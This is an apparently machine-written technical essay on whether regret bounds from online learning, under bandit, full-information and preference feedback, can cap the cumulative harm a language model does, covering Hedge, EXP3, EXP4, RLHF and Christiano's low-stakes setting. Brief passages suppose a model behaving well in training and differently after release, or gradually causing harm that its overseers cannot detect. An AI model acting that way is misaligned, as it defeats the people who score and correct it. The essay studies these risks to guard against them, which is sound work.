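# Bandit and Full-Information Feedback for Language Models: Can Regret Bounds Limit Cumulative Harm?

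## Regret bounds as limits on cumulative harm

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee for a program that learns while it acts. It limits how much worse the program can do, over a long run of decisions, than some chosen alternative would have done on the same decisions. Such bounds come from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies these programs. Language models also learn from feedback on what they do, and some AI safety researchers have proposed regret bounds as a limit on the total harm a model causes while people use it. How useful such a bound is depends largely on how much the program finds out after each decision.

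### Harm, regret and the comparator

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and writes another text, the response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each response for a given prompt. A language model is a policy, and training turns it into a different one.

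Suppose that the model answers T prompts in turn, and that each possible response y to the t-th prompt has a harm hₜ(y) between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as a response can be). Reward is 1 minus harm. The regret of the learner against a second policy π*, the comparator, is

Regret = Σₜ hₜ(yₜ) − Σₜ hₜ(π*),

where yₜ is the response that the learner gave in round t and hₜ(π*) is the average harm of the comparator's responses to the same prompt. Moving one term to the other side gives

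total harm of the learner = total harm of the comparator + regret.

A regret bound limits only the harm a learner does beyond the comparator's. If the comparator's responses have an average harm of 0.3 over a million prompts, a learner with a regret of 1,000, which is a very good result, still does 301,000 units of harm. Against a comparator with an average harm of 0.001, the same regret means a total of 2,000. Small regret doesn't prevent large cumulative harm when the comparator is harmful, so using a regret bound as a safety guarantee requires a separate argument that the comparator does little harm.

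Theorists bound regret rather than total loss because some loss is often unavoidable. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round and loses the squared distance to the true number. If the numbers come at random from a fixed distribution with variance σ², even a player who knows the distribution loses σ²T on average over T rounds. Regret therefore subtracts the loss of the best single guess. Orabona then lets an adversary pick the numbers instead, and regret is still a useful measure. This suits language models, because their users do not draw prompts from a fixed distribution.

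An algorithm is called "no-regret" when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that regret per round falls to zero or below. The name can mislead readers who care about total harm, because total regret can keep growing. If regret is √T, it rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, even though the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Regret usually compares the learner's loss with that of the single policy in some set that turns out best in hindsight. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) also defines dynamic regret, which uses the best policy in each round as the comparison. Dynamic regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, so a bound on it is a stronger guarantee and harder to obtain.

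Ordinary regret is calculated by evaluating the comparator on the rounds that the learner actually went through. This is a fair comparison when responses don't affect later prompts, but it can be badly misleading when they do. As *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) points out, a learner can then achieve low regret merely by making the comparator look bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an extreme case called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know which is which. An agent that lands in Hell incurs no further regret on its own sequence of states, because every action there is equally bad.

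The 2012 paper proposes using policy regret, which accounts for how the world might have reacted differently to the comparator's actions. In general, no learner that sees only the results of its own actions can guarantee sublinear policy regret. But if the world reacts only to a limited number of recent actions, the paper's method turns an ordinary regret bound of order √T into a policy-regret bound of order T^(2/3).

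Most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying every possible behaviour, which is a further problem when errors can be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that aims only to avoid catastrophe and can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

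### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed setting aside catastrophic single errors and solving the remaining problem first. In this low-stakes setting, no small number of the AI's decisions matters much, and only its average behaviour over a long period is important. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) rests a safety argument for AI research agents on this setting and restates both parts of the definition.

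The first quantity, ρ, bounds the difference in utility that any single decision can make. Christiano imagines that the AI gives a certain response now and then behaves in every later round as an aligned system would, meaning a system that does what its developers intend. The gap in expected utility between any two responses, under that assumption, is at most ρ. The later consequences of a response therefore count towards ρ, which deals with part of the trouble that ordinary regret has with lasting effects. The second quantity, k, is the delay before retraining: what happens in round t can change the model's behaviour only from about round t + k onwards. (This k is unrelated to K, the number of possible responses.)

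The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where the O allows for a constant factor. The comparator is aligned by definition, so the goal limits the comparator's harm as well as the regret.

When users begin to send a new kind of prompt, the model may behave badly until its developers score the new responses and retrain it. It makes about k bad decisions before this correction arrives, and each causes at most ρ harm, so the total harm from this delay is small as long as ρk is small compared with the total at stake.

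These bounds require feedback and retraining for as long as people use the model. If the developers train it once and then freeze it, no correction arrives, so the delay in the formula is at least T. The bound becomes ρT√T, which exceeds ρT, the total loss from making the worst possible decision every time. Good results before release are not enough to limit harm afterwards. A standard method turns a regret bound into a guarantee for a fixed model, but it assumes that all the data, before and after release, are independent draws from one distribution, and users change what they ask for. A model might also behave well in training and differently afterwards, which is one reason Buhl and colleagues want developers to evaluate every answer during deployment and retrain every k steps.

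Nobody has proved the O(ρk√T) goal for language models. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, has regret of order √T when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), but a neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano expects similar behaviour in practice and considers the experimental evidence broadly consistent with that. His comparator can also change from round to round, because it is always an aligned model about as capable as the learner, so the regret involved is closer to dynamic regret. The argument also assumes exact knowledge of the utilities, which Christiano concedes nobody will have. Whether the √T rate still holds when the learner sees only the scores of its own responses is a separate question.

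Decisions that are each low-stakes can add up to serious harm. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin that world gradually if the people who score the steps cannot tell which ones are bad.

### Full-information, bandit and preference feedback

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) compares the two classical kinds of feedback, which have the same actions, payoffs and benchmark but differ in what the learner observes. After each round, a learner with full-information feedback sees the harm of every response it could have given, while a learner with bandit feedback sees only the harm of the response it gave.

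*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives everyday examples of both kinds of feedback. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up that evening how all the others did, which is full information. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it but nothing about the headlines it didn't show, which is bandit feedback. Some cases fall in between, such as a shop that makes a sale and therefore knows the customer would have accepted any lower price. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing them.

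Bandit feedback forces the learner to explore by trying actions whose value is still uncertain. A learner that always takes the first action gets no evidence about whether the second is better. When the score measures harm, a failed trial is a harmful response to somebody's prompt, rather than the missed click it would be on a news site.

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to score one, and much human feedback for language models consists of such comparisons. To get from comparisons to rewards, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as follows for a prompt x, two responses y¹ and y², and a reward function r:

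P(y¹ preferred to y²) = exp r(x, y¹) / [exp r(x, y¹) + exp r(x, y²)] = σ(r(x, y¹) − r(x, y²)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and since Xiong and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, a rater in their model prefers the best possible response to the worst possible one only 73% of the time. A single comparison is thus a noisy signal.

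Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so the preferences would stay the same if every response to a prompt became worse by the same amount. Comparisons can therefore show that one response is less harmful than another, but not whether both are harmless or both are terrible. That is enough for regret, which is the difference between two totals on the same prompts. Determining total harm also requires knowing the comparator's level, which somebody has to establish by other means.

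### Human-feedback training as a contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which each round brings a new situation, here a prompt, before the learner acts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots follow instructions, has this form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to produce InstructGPT from its model GPT-3. Labellers first wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and from these OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that predicts the score of a response. After that the reinforcement learning began. One round of it runs like this:

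1. The training program picks a customer's prompt at random.
2. The model writes a complete response.
3. The reward model gives that response a score, and the program subtracts a penalty for moving away from the probabilities of the model that imitated the labellers.
4. The round ends, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The paper calls this "a bandit environment". The response has no effect on which prompt comes next, and Cai (2025) notes in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that a reinforcement learning problem without such effects reduces to a contextual bandit. The single action is the whole response. In the notation of *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the set of actions is V^L, all sequences of L tokens, where V is the set of tokens and L is the maximum length. Theoretical work still uses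 this description. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses RLHF as a contextual bandit with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The description fits single questions best, because in a long conversation the user's next message depends on the last reply, so the rounds are no longer independent.

InstructGPT also shows how far ordinary practice is from the low-stakes setting. Comparison collection and reinforcement learning can alternate indefinitely, but most of OpenAI's comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models, and the company used no data from customers who had the models in production. The reward also differed from 1 minus harm, because labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. OpenAI at one point asked them to mark potentially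 harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Even a tight bound on regret in such a reward would imply little about harm.

### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers worked on the same problem before chatbots, under the name bandit structured prediction. "Structured" means that the output has many connected parts, such as the words of a sentence. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) describes a system that samples one translation of each sentence, receives a loss for it, and shifts its weights away from that translation's features in proportion to the loss. The system never receives a correct translation. The loss simulates a user's rating and is based on BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with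 a human reference translation.

The experiment adapted a translation system built from parliamentary proceedings to news text. Without adaptation the system scored 0.2579, and a system with full information about news text scored 0.2854. Learning from single ratings reached 0.2705, which closed a little under half of the gap. A rival method that compared two translations per round reached 0.2731 but needed twice as much feedback. Bandit feedback can evidently improve a language system, but this was an easy case because the learner only re-ranked a short list of candidates from the old system. The accompanying theorem also shows only that the method settles at a point where small changes bring no further gain, and it does not bound the loss incurred before then.

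*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach to neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) applied it with ratings that imitated the coarseness and inconsistency of human judges. Their system still improved, though it had a good start from training on about 190,000 translated sentences, as is common when feedback is so sparse. They also calculated that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a sentence of twenty tokens has about 10^94 possible translations, of which the learner can test only one. Cai finds no marked algorithmic difference between these translation systems and today's RLHF.

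### Vacuous bounds

When the harm in each round lies between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds cannot exceed T, whatever the learner does. A regret bound of T or more is therefore correct but rules nothing out.

Suppose a theorem guarantees regret of at most 50√T after T rounds, and each round can cause at most one unit of harm. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 1,581, which is more than the 1,000 units of harm that the worst possible learner could cause. The bound equals the worst case at 2,500 rounds and rules out some outcomes only after that. After a million rounds it limits regret to 50,000, or an average of 0.05 per round, which may or may not be tolerable. In general, a bound of C√T is vacuous for the first C² rounds.

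The same arithmetic applies to the low-stakes goal. If the constant factor is 1, ρk√T falls below the worst possible total of ρT only when T exceeds k². That takes more than 100 decisions if the delay k is 10 decisions, and more than a million if it is 1,000.

For language models, the problem is the size of C. If C² had to be as large as the number of possible responses, a bound for the twenty-token translations of Nguyen and colleagues would be vacuous for the first 10^94 rounds.

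## Why scoring only the sampled response is so costly

The constant C in a regret bound of C√T depends on K, the number of responses the learner can choose from, and on how much it finds out about them. C grows like √(ln K) with full-information feedback and roughly like √K with bandit feedback. Two closely related algorithms achieve these rates, and their proofs differ in a single step.

In the simplest version of the problem, every round has the same prompt, but the harm of each response may change from round to round. The comparator is then the single response with the least total harm. When prompts vary, the natural comparators are policies, and the bounds also depend on the number of candidate policies.

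### Hedge: learning from every response

The Hedge algorithm, also known as exponential weights, keeps a running total L(y) of the harm that each response y would have done so far. In the next round it gives response y with probability

p(y) = exp(−ηL(y)) / W,

where W is the sum of exp(−ηL(y)) over all K responses. The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how sharply the algorithm reacts to past harm. If one response has done a unit more harm than another, it is less likely by a factor of e^η.

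The proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) follows W through the rounds. All totals start at 0, so W starts at K. After T rounds W is still at least exp(−ηL*), where L* is the total harm of the best response, because that term is part of the sum. In each round, W changes by the factor Σ p(y) exp(−ηh(y)). Two standard inequalities, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≤ e^x, show that this factor is at most exp(−ηm + η²v/2). Here m = Σ p(y)h(y) is the learner's expected harm in that round and v = Σ p(y)h(y)² is its expected squared harm. Multiplying the factors of all rounds, comparing the product with the lower limit on W and taking logarithms gives

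expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ vₜ.

The term (ln K)/η arises because the best response starts with only a 1/K share of the probability and needs an accumulated advantage of about (ln K)/η to make up for it. The other term is the regret added by reacting to each round's harms, and it grows with η.

Harm never exceeds 1, so the sum of the vₜ is at most T. The best choice of η then gives regret of at most √(2T ln K). A sharper estimate of the same factor halves this bound to √(T ln K / 2). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this result, which comes from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

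No algorithm can improve much on Hedge's bound in general. Suppose the harm of every response in every round is an independent fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Any learner's expected total harm is then T/2. When T and K are large, the response with the least total harm will be about √(T ln K / 2) below that, so the learner's regret against it is about as large as Hedge's bound.

### EXP3: learning from one response

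With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the harm of the response it gave each round, so it can't update the totals for the other responses. EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) estimates the harm of every response and runs Hedge on the estimates. The estimate for the response given is its harm divided by the probability of giving it, h(y)/p(y), and the estimate for every other response is 0.

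If a response has harm 0.5 and the learner gives it 1% of the time, its estimated harm is 50 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.5. The estimate is therefore unbiased but extremely noisy. Its mean square is h(y)²/p(y), or 25 here, while the square of the true harm is 0.25.

The Hedge inequality requires only that harms are not negative, so it also holds for the estimates. The one quantity that changes is v, whose average becomes

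Σ p(y) · h(y)²/p(y) = Σ h(y)² ≤ K.

Each response contributes at most 1 to v, however rarely the learner gives it, because the p(y) in front cancels the division by p(y). With K responses, v can therefore be as large as K, whereas with full information it was at most 1. The bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, which equals √(2KT ln K) at the best η. A variant called Tsallis-INF uses a different formula for the probabilities, which removes the logarithm and leaves regret of order √(KT).

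These bounds are on expected regret, averaged over the learner's random choices, but a developer who wants to limit harm cares about the run that actually happens. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, explain that EXP3's estimates vary too much to support a high-probability guarantee for a single run. They analyse a modified algorithm, Exp3.P, which gives a bonus to responses with low probability and mixes in some uniformly random choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)), which still includes the factor √K.

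### One better response hidden among K

No algorithm can avoid the factor of √K. Suppose that every response causes harm with probability 1/2, except for one, unknown to the learner, which causes it with probability 1/2 − ε. Over T rounds the learner can try each response only T/K times on average, and it needs roughly 1/ε² tries to detect a difference of ε. If ε is about √(K/T), the learner runs out of rounds before it can reliably identify the better response. In most rounds it therefore incurs ε more expected harm than the better response would, for a total regret of about εT = √(KT).

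Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make this argument rigorous by proving that every bandit algorithm has expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem of this type. Full information would make the same problem much easier, because the learner would see T outcomes for each response instead of T/K.

The difference is large even for small K. The table gives the bounds for a million rounds, where the worst possible total is 1,000,000.

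| Possible responses (K) | Full-information bound, √(T ln K / 2) | EXP3 bound, √(2KT ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,500 | about 30,000 |
| 50,000 (one token) | about 2,300 | about 1,040,000 |
| 10^2349 (500 tokens) | about 52,000 | about 10^1180 |

Even if each response is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, EXP3's regret bound is vacuous for about the first 1.08 million rounds, because it doesn't drop below the worst possible regret until then.

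### The numbers for a response of 500 tokens

A response of 500 tokens is a few paragraphs long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^500 such responses, so K is about 10^2349. The natural logarithm of K is 500 × ln 50,000, or about 5,410.

The full-information bound is still useful with a number this large. It falls below the worst case after about 2,700 rounds, and after a million rounds it limits regret to about 52,000, or 5% of the rounds. But the bound concerns only how much data the learner needs. Nobody could run Hedge on this problem, because it would have to store 10^2349 running totals and receive that many scores each round.

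With bandit feedback, no bound that covers every possible assignment of harms can rule out much until T is comparable to K. A system that had answered a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have answered about 4 × 10^26, far fewer than the 10^2349 possible responses. Most of those responses are gibberish, but even if grammar and good sense left only two choices for each token, there would still be 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. Splitting the response into 500 separate choices doesn't by itself remove the problem, because the dependence on length remains exponential when the only score comes at the end.

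People can also score only a fraction of what a widely used model writes. Christiano has noted that random checks preserve a regret guarantee but weaken it. If the learner gets feedback on a random fraction x of the rounds, its expected regret over all rounds is 1/x times its regret on the checked ones. A bound of C√T then becomes C√(T/x), so checking 1% of rounds makes the bound ten times larger. For 500 tokens and a million rounds, the full-information bound would rise to about 520,000, more than half of the worst possible total.

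### A combination lock with pass/fail feedback

A combination lock shows the same difficulty without any statistics. The lock has L symbols, each with V possible values, so there are K = V^L combinations. An attempt has harm 0 if all L symbols are right and harm 1 otherwise, and the correct combination never changes. The learner sees only whether its own attempt passed.

A failed attempt rules out only one combination. If all K combinations are equally likely at the start, a learner that never repeats itself fails (K − 1)/2 times on average before it opens the lock. That is about 500 failures for a bicycle lock with three digits, and about 10^2349 for a response of 500 tokens. After T rounds, where T is smaller than K, the expected number of failures is at least T − T(T + 1)/(2K). For 500-token responses and any realistic T, this is almost T, so the learner's expected regret is almost the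 worst possible.

With full-information feedback, the learner sees the harm of every combination after the first round, including the only one with harm 0, so its regret is at most 1.

The lock is a worst case in which only one response is acceptable. Many real prompts have many harmless answers, and a polite refusal is often acceptable too. If a fraction q of the responses is acceptable, random attempts find one after about 1/q rounds, regardless of K. The lock is a better model for tasks in which acceptable responses are rare and near misses score zero, such as writing a long proof that a checker marks only as valid or invalid.

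### Does gradient descent avoid the problem?

Nobody trains language models with EXP3. The √T in Christiano's low-stakes goal comes from stochastic gradient descent, and his formula, O(ρk√T), does not contain K. In his argument for a model with perfect feedback, the developers sample a response, use its utility to form an unbiased estimate of the model's expected utility, and take a gradient step on that estimate. He acknowledges in *low stakes alignment* that the √T guarantee covers only convex losses.

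The standard bound for gradient descent shows where K could be hiding. In the form that *Online Learning* gives, for convex losses and a step size α, it is

regret ≤ D²/(2α) + (α/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖²,

where D is the distance between the initial parameters and the comparator's parameters, and ‖gₜ‖ is the length of the gradient estimate in round t. If the mean square of that length never exceeds G², the best step size gives expected regret of at most DG√T. Writing this as O(√T) treats D and G as constants. Christiano's ρ limits how much the utility of two responses can differ, but it doesn't limit how long the gradient estimate can be.

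If the parameters are the K probabilities themselves, expected harm, Σ p(y)h(y), is linear in them and therefore convex, and EXP3's estimate is an unbiased estimate of its gradient. D is about 1 when the learner starts from equal probabilities, but G is large. If every response has harm 1, the squared length of the estimate is 1/p(y)², where y is the response the learner gave. Its mean is Σ 1/p(y), which is at least K² for any set of probabilities. So G is at least K, and the regret bound is no better than K√T, which is vacuous for the first K² rounds. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) also notes that EXP3's estimates can be so large that online gradient descent gets a poor gradient bound. EXP3 does better because its analysis weights each squared estimate by the probability of the response.

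Language models instead give each option a score, called a logit, and convert these scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. In a policy with one adjustable logit z(y) for each complete response, p(y) is proportional to exp(z(y)). The usual gradient estimate is the reward of the sampled response times the gradient of its log-probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, the length of this estimate is at most √2, however large K is. This solves the variance problem, but expected harm is no longer a convex function of the logits, so the √T theorem doesn't apply.

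On the combination lock, the gradient of the probability of passing has a length of at most √2 · p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of the correct combination. This length is almost zero when p is 10^−2349. Even a learner that calculated the gradient exactly would need about K steps of size 1 to raise p from 1/K to 1/2, if all the wrong combinations remain equally likely.

With sampled attempts, the reward is 0 after every failure, so the gradient estimate is also 0. The parameters therefore don't change until the first success, which takes 1/p rounds on average if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Using harm in place of reward makes little difference, because each failure only lowers the probability of the combination that failed and spreads the lost probability over all the others.

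These two parametrisations illustrate a general restriction. The √(KT)/20 lower bound applies to every learner, including gradient descent. If a parametrisation makes the loss convex for every possible assignment of harms, and can represent a comparator that always gives the same response for each of the K responses, then DG must be at least √K/20. Otherwise, gradient descent's regret would fall below the lower bound over a long enough run. A useful √T guarantee therefore requires both an unbiased estimate and a limit on the possible harms or the comparators that rules out the hard cases.

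### Why Christiano expects training to work anyway

In the examples above, each response had its own parameter, so a score for one response carried no information about the others. Neural networks are more constrained because all responses share the same weights, so a gradient step after one response changes the probabilities of many similar ones. The bound for gradient descent therefore depends on the parametrisation and need not include K explicitly.

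In an extreme case, a policy has only one adjustable choice, whether to decline a certain kind of request or answer it as before. There are still 10^2349 possible responses, but the learner compares only two options. If it runs EXP3 on them, its regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,700. But regret is now measured only against the better of two fixed ways of behaving, and both may do a lot of harm.

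In an online exchange about Christiano's research agenda, a commenter raised the objection about K, pointing out that bandit bounds seem to require an exponential number of scores before they guarantee anything per round. Christiano replied that two quantities are involved. One is the number of hypotheses the learner competes with, which is exponential but appears only inside a logarithm. The other is the difficulty of exploration, which he described as the number of options the learner has to try at random before it is sure to get a useful signal. The number of possible outputs is an upper limit on that difficulty. In many problems the difficulty is much smaller, although it depends on messy details.

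On the combination lock, the two numbers are nearly the same, because a learner may have to try almost every combination. Christiano gave two reasons to expect better in practice. If training starts with imitation of good examples, he expects the difficulty of exploration to depend on how accurate the imitation is, not on the number of possible outputs. He also observed that exploration is manageable in many reinforcement learning problems despite a huge number of options, for various complicated reasons. Developers could see whether training was working, so he did not think this part of his plan needed a provable bound.

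The commenter then asked about methods that work well in practice but have only an exponential guarantee. Such a method might later be used on a hard task, or a change of context might make many tasks harder to learn at once. This is a serious objection to using the bound as a limit on harm. The low-stakes argument relies on regret bounds because they hold when users change what they ask for, while a record of successful training covers only the prompts that have already come up.

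Christiano proposes handling changing prompts by continuing to retrain, and he has said he would revise his optimism about neural networks if experiments contradicted it. He also requires that the aligned model used as the comparator be easy for gradient descent to find. The combination lock does not meet this condition, because gradient descent has almost no chance of finding the policy that opens the lock, even though that policy is simple to describe.

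The available successes also had favourable starting points, since InstructGPT and the translation system of Nguyen and colleagues had both learned from examples before their reinforcement learning began. They are evidence that gradient descent can improve a model that already gives fairly good responses some of the time, but much weaker evidence about harms that the model could avoid only with a response it almost never samples. If the starting model gives the right response once in a hundred attempts, it should sample that response after about a hundred rounds, however large K is, but if it does so once in 10^12 attempts, it will almost certainly not sample it in a million rounds of retraining.

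## Competing with a finite set of candidate policies

A regret bound is smaller when the learner has fewer alternatives to match. In the earlier example, the learner had two options, declining a kind of request or answering it as before, and the number of possible texts did not affect the bound. The same approach works for any finite set of N policies that the developers fix in advance, such as N fine-tuned versions of one language model, or one model with N different sets of standing instructions. The comparator is the policy in the set that would have done the least total harm over the T rounds. Theorists call this problem "bandits with expert advice", where the experts are the policies.

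### EXP4

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed the standard algorithm, EXP4 (EXP3 with experts), in 2002. It keeps a weight q(j) for each policy πⱼ, and every weight starts at 1/N. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, one round runs like this:

1. A prompt arrives, and each policy assigns a probability πⱼ(y) to every response y.
2. The learner samples a response from the weighted mixture, p(y) = Σⱼ q(j)πⱼ(y).
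3. It observes the harm h(y) of that response and divides it by p(y), as in EXP3.
4. It estimates the harm of each policy as πⱼ(y)h(y)/p(y).
5. It adds each estimate to that policy's running total Lⱼ and makes the new weights proportional to exp(−ηLⱼ).

Suppose two policies have equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to the sampled response. Then p is 0.2, and if the response has harm 1, the policies' estimates are 1.5 and 0.5. One score therefore changes the total of every policy that might have given the response. The learner needs only the N probabilities of the response it sampled, which language models can calculate, so EXP4 could run in practice with a few hundred models.

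The regret proof is the one for EXP3 with small changes. The weights now cover N policies, so ln N replaces ln K. The variance term is still at most K on average, because squaring a policy's average estimate never gives more than averaging the squares. The result is

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT/2,

which equals √(2KT ln N) at the best η. Of the two quantities that Christiano distinguished, the number of hypotheses is here N and the difficulty of exploration is K. For a response of 500 tokens, the factor √K makes the bound vacuous even if there are only two policies.

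### Policies as options

The learner can remove the regret bound's dependence on K, the number of possible responses, by ignoring the texts and running EXP3 on the policies themselves. Each round, it picks one policy at random, lets it answer, and attributes the harm to that policy alone. With N policies and T rounds, its regret is at most √(2NT ln N). The Tsallis-INF variant reduces this bound to order √(NT).

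EXP4's estimates also achieve this without discarding the information about the other policies. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of the best known general bound, which goes back to Kale (2014) and replaces K with the smaller of K and N. The replacement is possible because the variance term cannot exceed the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy gives to that response. This sum is at most K because no probability exceeds 1, and at most N because each policy's probabilities add up to 1.

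When N is no larger than K, the bound is of order √(NT). No algorithm can improve on that in general, because if the policies always give different responses from one another, this is an ordinary bandit problem with N options, and the √(NT)/20 lower bound applies.

### The price of bandit information

In multiclass classification, the learner gives each example one of K labels. It then sees the correct label under full information, but under bandit feedback it learns only whether its own label was correct.

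Suppose that one of 1,000 policies never makes a mistake. With full information, the learner can choose the most popular label among the remaining policies and discard every policy that was wrong. Each of the learner's mistakes removes at least half of the remaining policies, so it makes at most 9 mistakes. With bandit feedback, it can discard only the policies that gave the same wrong label. If every policy gives a different label, each mistake removes only one policy, and the learner may make 999 mistakes. Because the comparator does no harm, both bounds limit total harm, however long the run. But a single incorrect score can void these guarantees by eliminating the faultless policy.

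Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared the two kinds of feedback for every possible class of policies. They showed that bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8K log K when some policy is always right, and multiplies regret by at most about √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, when no policy is perfect. Some classes come close to both limits. They also replaced ln N with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence can force on the best deterministic learner with full information. It never exceeds log₂ N and is finite even for some infinite classes. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, proved that for learners that choose at random, bandit feedback multiplies mistakes by at most order K, without the logarithm.

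These results still contain K. When each example has exactly one correct label, a small set of policies allows much lower regret. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, proved that the best achievable regret is then, up to logarithmic factors,

min{N + √T, √(KT log N)}.

The improvement comes from the sparsity of the rewards, nearly all of which are zero. EXP4's variance term adds up the squared harms of all K labels, and K − 1 of them have harm 1. The 2024 algorithm subtracts 1 from every harm, so the correct label counts as −1 and every other label as 0. Regret stays the same because the learner's and the comparator's harms shift by the same amount, but the sum of squares falls from K − 1 to 1.

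Negative harms can make the weights jump. If the learner gives the correct label when it had only a tiny probability p of doing so, the label's estimated harm is −1/p, and exponential weights would multiply the weight of the policies that chose it by e^(η/p). To prevent this, the algorithm adds a log-barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any policy's weight approaches zero, so that no weight can more than double in a round. The penalty adds regret of order N log(NT), and the rest of the bound, √(T log N), matches the full-information rate.

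The lower bound shows why regret can't depend only logarithmically on N. Its construction has C equally common prompts and a default response that is correct a third of the time on each. On one unknown special prompt, one unknown other response is correct two thirds of the time. Each of the N = CK policies gives the default everywhere except on a single prompt, where it gives one of K other responses. A learner that always gives the default loses 1/3 whenever the special prompt appears, or T/(3C) in total. A learner that searches for the better response needs on the order of CK attempts, most of which do worse than the default. When C is about √(T/K), both strategies have regret of order √(KT). For smaller N, a similar construction gives N + √T. With full information, the learner would see the correct response every time the special prompt appeared, and would identify the better response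 after a few appearances.

When K is very large, N + √T is the smaller of the two expressions, so the bandit bound grows linearly with the number of policies, N, while the full-information bound grows only with √(ln N).

### A thousand policies, then ten million

The table gives the bounds for a million rounds of 500-token responses.

| Method | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on policies, full information, √(T ln N / 2) | about 1,900 | about 2,800 |
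| EXP4, √(2KT ln N) | about 10^1178 | about 10^1178 |
| EXP3 on policies, √(2NT ln N) | about 118,000 | about 18 million |
| One correct response, N + √T without constants or logarithms | 2,000 | about 10 million |
| One correct response, with the constants in the proof | about 337,000 | about 4.8 billion |

For 1,000 policies, the algorithm's guarantee becomes better than that of EXP3 on policies only after about 11 million rounds, although the rate N + √T looks almost as good as the full-information rate. This is because of the constants in the proof by Erez and colleagues, where the term 16N ln(NT) alone is about 332,000.

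With ten million policies, every bandit bound in the table is vacuous, and better constants wouldn't help. Suppose that each policy always gives a different response and only one response is acceptable, as in the combination lock with N combinations. If all the policies are equally likely to be the right one, any learner fails at least 950,000 times on average in a million rounds, because it can try at most a tenth of the policies.

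Identifying a good policy can require much less data than keeping regret low. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, assume that prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that the rewards of all responses to a prompt add up to at most s. Up to logarithmic factors, (s/ε² + K/ε) log N rounds are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with N, even with bandit feedback. For a support service with 100 fixed replies, one correct reply per question and a billion candidate policies, the formula gives about 400,000 rounds at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

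That count excludes any harm done during the search, and the paper's more practical algorithm begins by choosing replies uniformly at random. Developers could do this in a test environment where bad replies hurt nobody, but not with real users. The term K/ε also rules the method out for free text.

### Several acceptable responses and overlapping policies

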